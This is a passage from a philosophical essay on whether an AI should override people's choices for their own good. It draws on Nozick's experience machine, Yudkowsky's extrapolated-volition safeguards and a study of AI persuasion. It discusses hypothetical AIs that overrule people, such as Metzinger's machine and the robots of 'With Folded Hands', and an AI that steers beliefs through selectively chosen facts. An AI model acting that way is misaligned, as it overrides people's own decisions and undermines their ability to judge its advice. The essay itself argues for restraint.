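Metzinger's machine assumes that people care above all about how their lives feel. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already challenged that assumption in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they chose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and inferred that they care about more than experiences. He thought they also want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person rather than "an indeterminate blob" in a tank, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

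Nozick imagined further machines to supply what the tank lacks. One would turn a person into whoever they wanted to be, and another would produce any result in the world that they would have produced. He was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them. Nora might have the same complaint about an AI that handed her the finished proof.

In experiments, most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found in 2014 that 84 per cent of participants would not plug in, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found 71 per cent with a shorter version in 2018. But about a third of Weijers's refusers seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Without those answers, 78 per cent still refuse. Philosophers were no better at sticking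 to the terms in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, where failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the other people who did.

The psychologist and philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment by telling people that they were already in the machine and asking if they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose to leave when they were told nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard argues that people's attachment to the life they know, along with aversion to risk, may explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

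Familiarity clearly matters, but about half of De Brigard's participants were willing to leave everyone they had ever known for a life they knew nothing about, or for one in Monaco. Attachment to the familiar can't explain that choice. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used variants like De Brigard's to deny that people widely prefer reality. It is safer to conclude that many people value reality, but not above everything else.

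The claim about what people want depends on how bad reality is. Nozick excluded comparisons with dire lives, such as those of torture, so his argument gives little reason to think that people would choose reality if it were as bad as Metzinger's machine believes. Only 13 per cent chose reality when it meant prison, which suggests that most people would not.

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Read the Sequences, 2007), Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery, and that real science would be unable to compete. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. He values a discovery only if someone really makes it and someone enjoys it. He also values freedom, which for him includes people getting where they are by their own efforts. If an "external puppet master" had arranged their happiness,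 he would think less of the outcome even if they never found out.

A hedonist could agree that this is what Yudkowsky wants but reply that the pill would still make his life better. Under CEV, though, the AI would have to respect Yudkowsky's refusal if he would still refuse after learning the facts. His argument is limited in another way, because Stock's pill offers extra enjoyment to a man who is already doing well. Refusing it doesn't commit him to refusing relief from misery. Similarly, Nora could want both a real proof and a pill for the two years afterwards.

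### Warnings and instructions

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) contains two safeguards against an AI that believes it knows better. One concerns how people should treat each other. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks that settles it, because humans are too unreliable at working out what a friend would want and too eager to interfere with other people's lives "for their own good". Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children.

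He does not simply extend this rule to machines. He imagines a genie that starts to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, is told to stop answering back, and grants the wish. If Fred dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting him. The example is persuasive because death is permanent and Fred plainly didn't want it. Nora's case is different because she would recover after two years and understands what she is asking for.

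The other safeguard is to give extrapolation more weight as a reason to stop something than as a reason to do something. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our wisest future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As an invented illustration, suppose each step away from people's present understanding halves the weight of an instruction but reduces the weight of a warning by only a tenth. After three steps, 80 per cent support for an instruction counts as 10 per cent, while the same support for a warning counts as 58 per cent. If the AI needs 50 per cent to act, it heeds the warning and ignores the instruction.

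This rule doesn't help Metzinger's machine, even though "stop having children" is worded as a warning. For Yudkowsky, the agreement an action needs depends on how much of the future it rules out. Avoiding a narrow set of outcomes takes little agreement, but steering humanity into one takes a great deal. Ending human reproduction would rule out every future with people in it beyond the present generations, so it would need the strongest possible agreement. The same reasoning applies to the claim about desire. "Never get anything you want" would exclude almost every life people now lead, unlike a real warning such as "you will regret this particular purchase."

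In the same paper, Yudkowsky reports that he changed his mind about these rules two days after writing them. He now thought they might make the scheme too hard to improve, and that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the scheme entirely. He relied more on two other features. When people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. And if those wishes were against having such an AI at all, it should replace itself or switch itself off.

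### Is explaining neutral?

Informing people seems to be the most modest response to an unwelcome finding. It respects the rule about Fred, who can always listen and disagree, only if the person explaining has no great power to change his mind.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how strong that power is. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human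 persuaders. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI raised donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI changed opinions by providing information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. Persuasion depended more on how many factual claims an AI or a person made than on how many of them were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

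The AI in these experiments was told to persuade people, so the results don't show that an AI asked for a balanced account would push them in one direction. Participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger about politics, and may care less about a policy than Nora does about her theorem. But the results show that a stream of facts can change minds effectively, so Nora could not tell from the AI's style whether it was informing her or steering her. Even if every statement is true, the AI has to choose which ones to include. It could describe in detail the mathematicians who felt empty after their great proofs, and mention in half a sentence those who were delighted for years.

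This weakens Yudkowsky's test for a short-distance extrapolation, which is whether the person would readily agree with it. If an AI can talk people into many different conclusions, their agreement is poor evidence that it has found what they really want. Metzinger imagines his machine gently and precisely drawing people's attention to its results, but their agreement wouldn't show whether a result was correct or a well-argued mistake. Gloor would be more willing to accept the machine's view if it won people over "without trickery", but people who can't check the facts may also accept an honest mistake.

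Asking people again months later may be a better test. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had nearly vanished. An AI could therefore explain its finding to Nora in about as many words as a person would use, let another AI argue the opposite case, and ask her again after several months without reminding her. Her agreement then would mean more than agreement at the end of the conversation. This would not work if she talked to the same AI every day, because it could keep renewing its influence.

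### Overriding people for their own good

Some AI developers write rules against paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices for that person's own benefit. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, quotes one such rule, under which the model should point out risks that users may not have considered and then respect their choice, because they have to live with the consequences. According to the specification, it is also usually a mistake to withhold help on the grounds that a person can't handle it. If people were wrong about what their desires lead to, this second reason would be much weaker, but the first would still hold, because Nora would still be the one living through the two empty years.

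Part of the case for guidance comes from Kazeev and Phan, who argue that free choice based only on self-interest doesn't reliably make people's lives go well. They cite research that links attention to oneself with depression and anxiety, and attention to others with wellbeing. Some of the causation may run the other way, since depressed people often turn inward, but Kazeev and Phan also cite evidence that encouraging people to help others can improve wellbeing. An assistant that only obeys would never suggest helping others. They also warn that heavy-handed guidance provokes resistance. If the AI keeps lecturing Nora about emptiness, she may work on the theorem more stubbornly and stop listening to advice that would have helped her.

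Overriding someone is easier to defend when the harm is severe and permanent and the person plainly misunderstands the situation, as with the man about to drink bleach. It is also easier when the person has asked in advance to be overridden. An addict might tell an AI in the morning to refuse to order drugs for him that night, however much he begs. The AI would then be enforcing his own decision, though it would still have to judge whether a later change of mind was sincere or came from another craving.

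A superintelligence has reasons for restraint that a friend doesn't. A friend who wrongly talks Nora out of pursuing her theorem harms one person, and the happy careers of other mathematicians may reveal the mistake. If an AI wrongly stopped everyone from pursuing ambitions like hers, it would harm all of them and leave nobody whose life could reveal the mistake. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. Even if the robots were right about every cause of pain, they would have ignored most of what their owners wanted.

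*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and mentions individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions. For Nora's theorem, the obvious answer is Nora. Children are a harder case, because parents and schools shape what they want long before they can judge the results, and an AI tutor would too. People who don't yet exist, whom Metzinger's machine claims to be helping, can't hear its argument or disagree with it.
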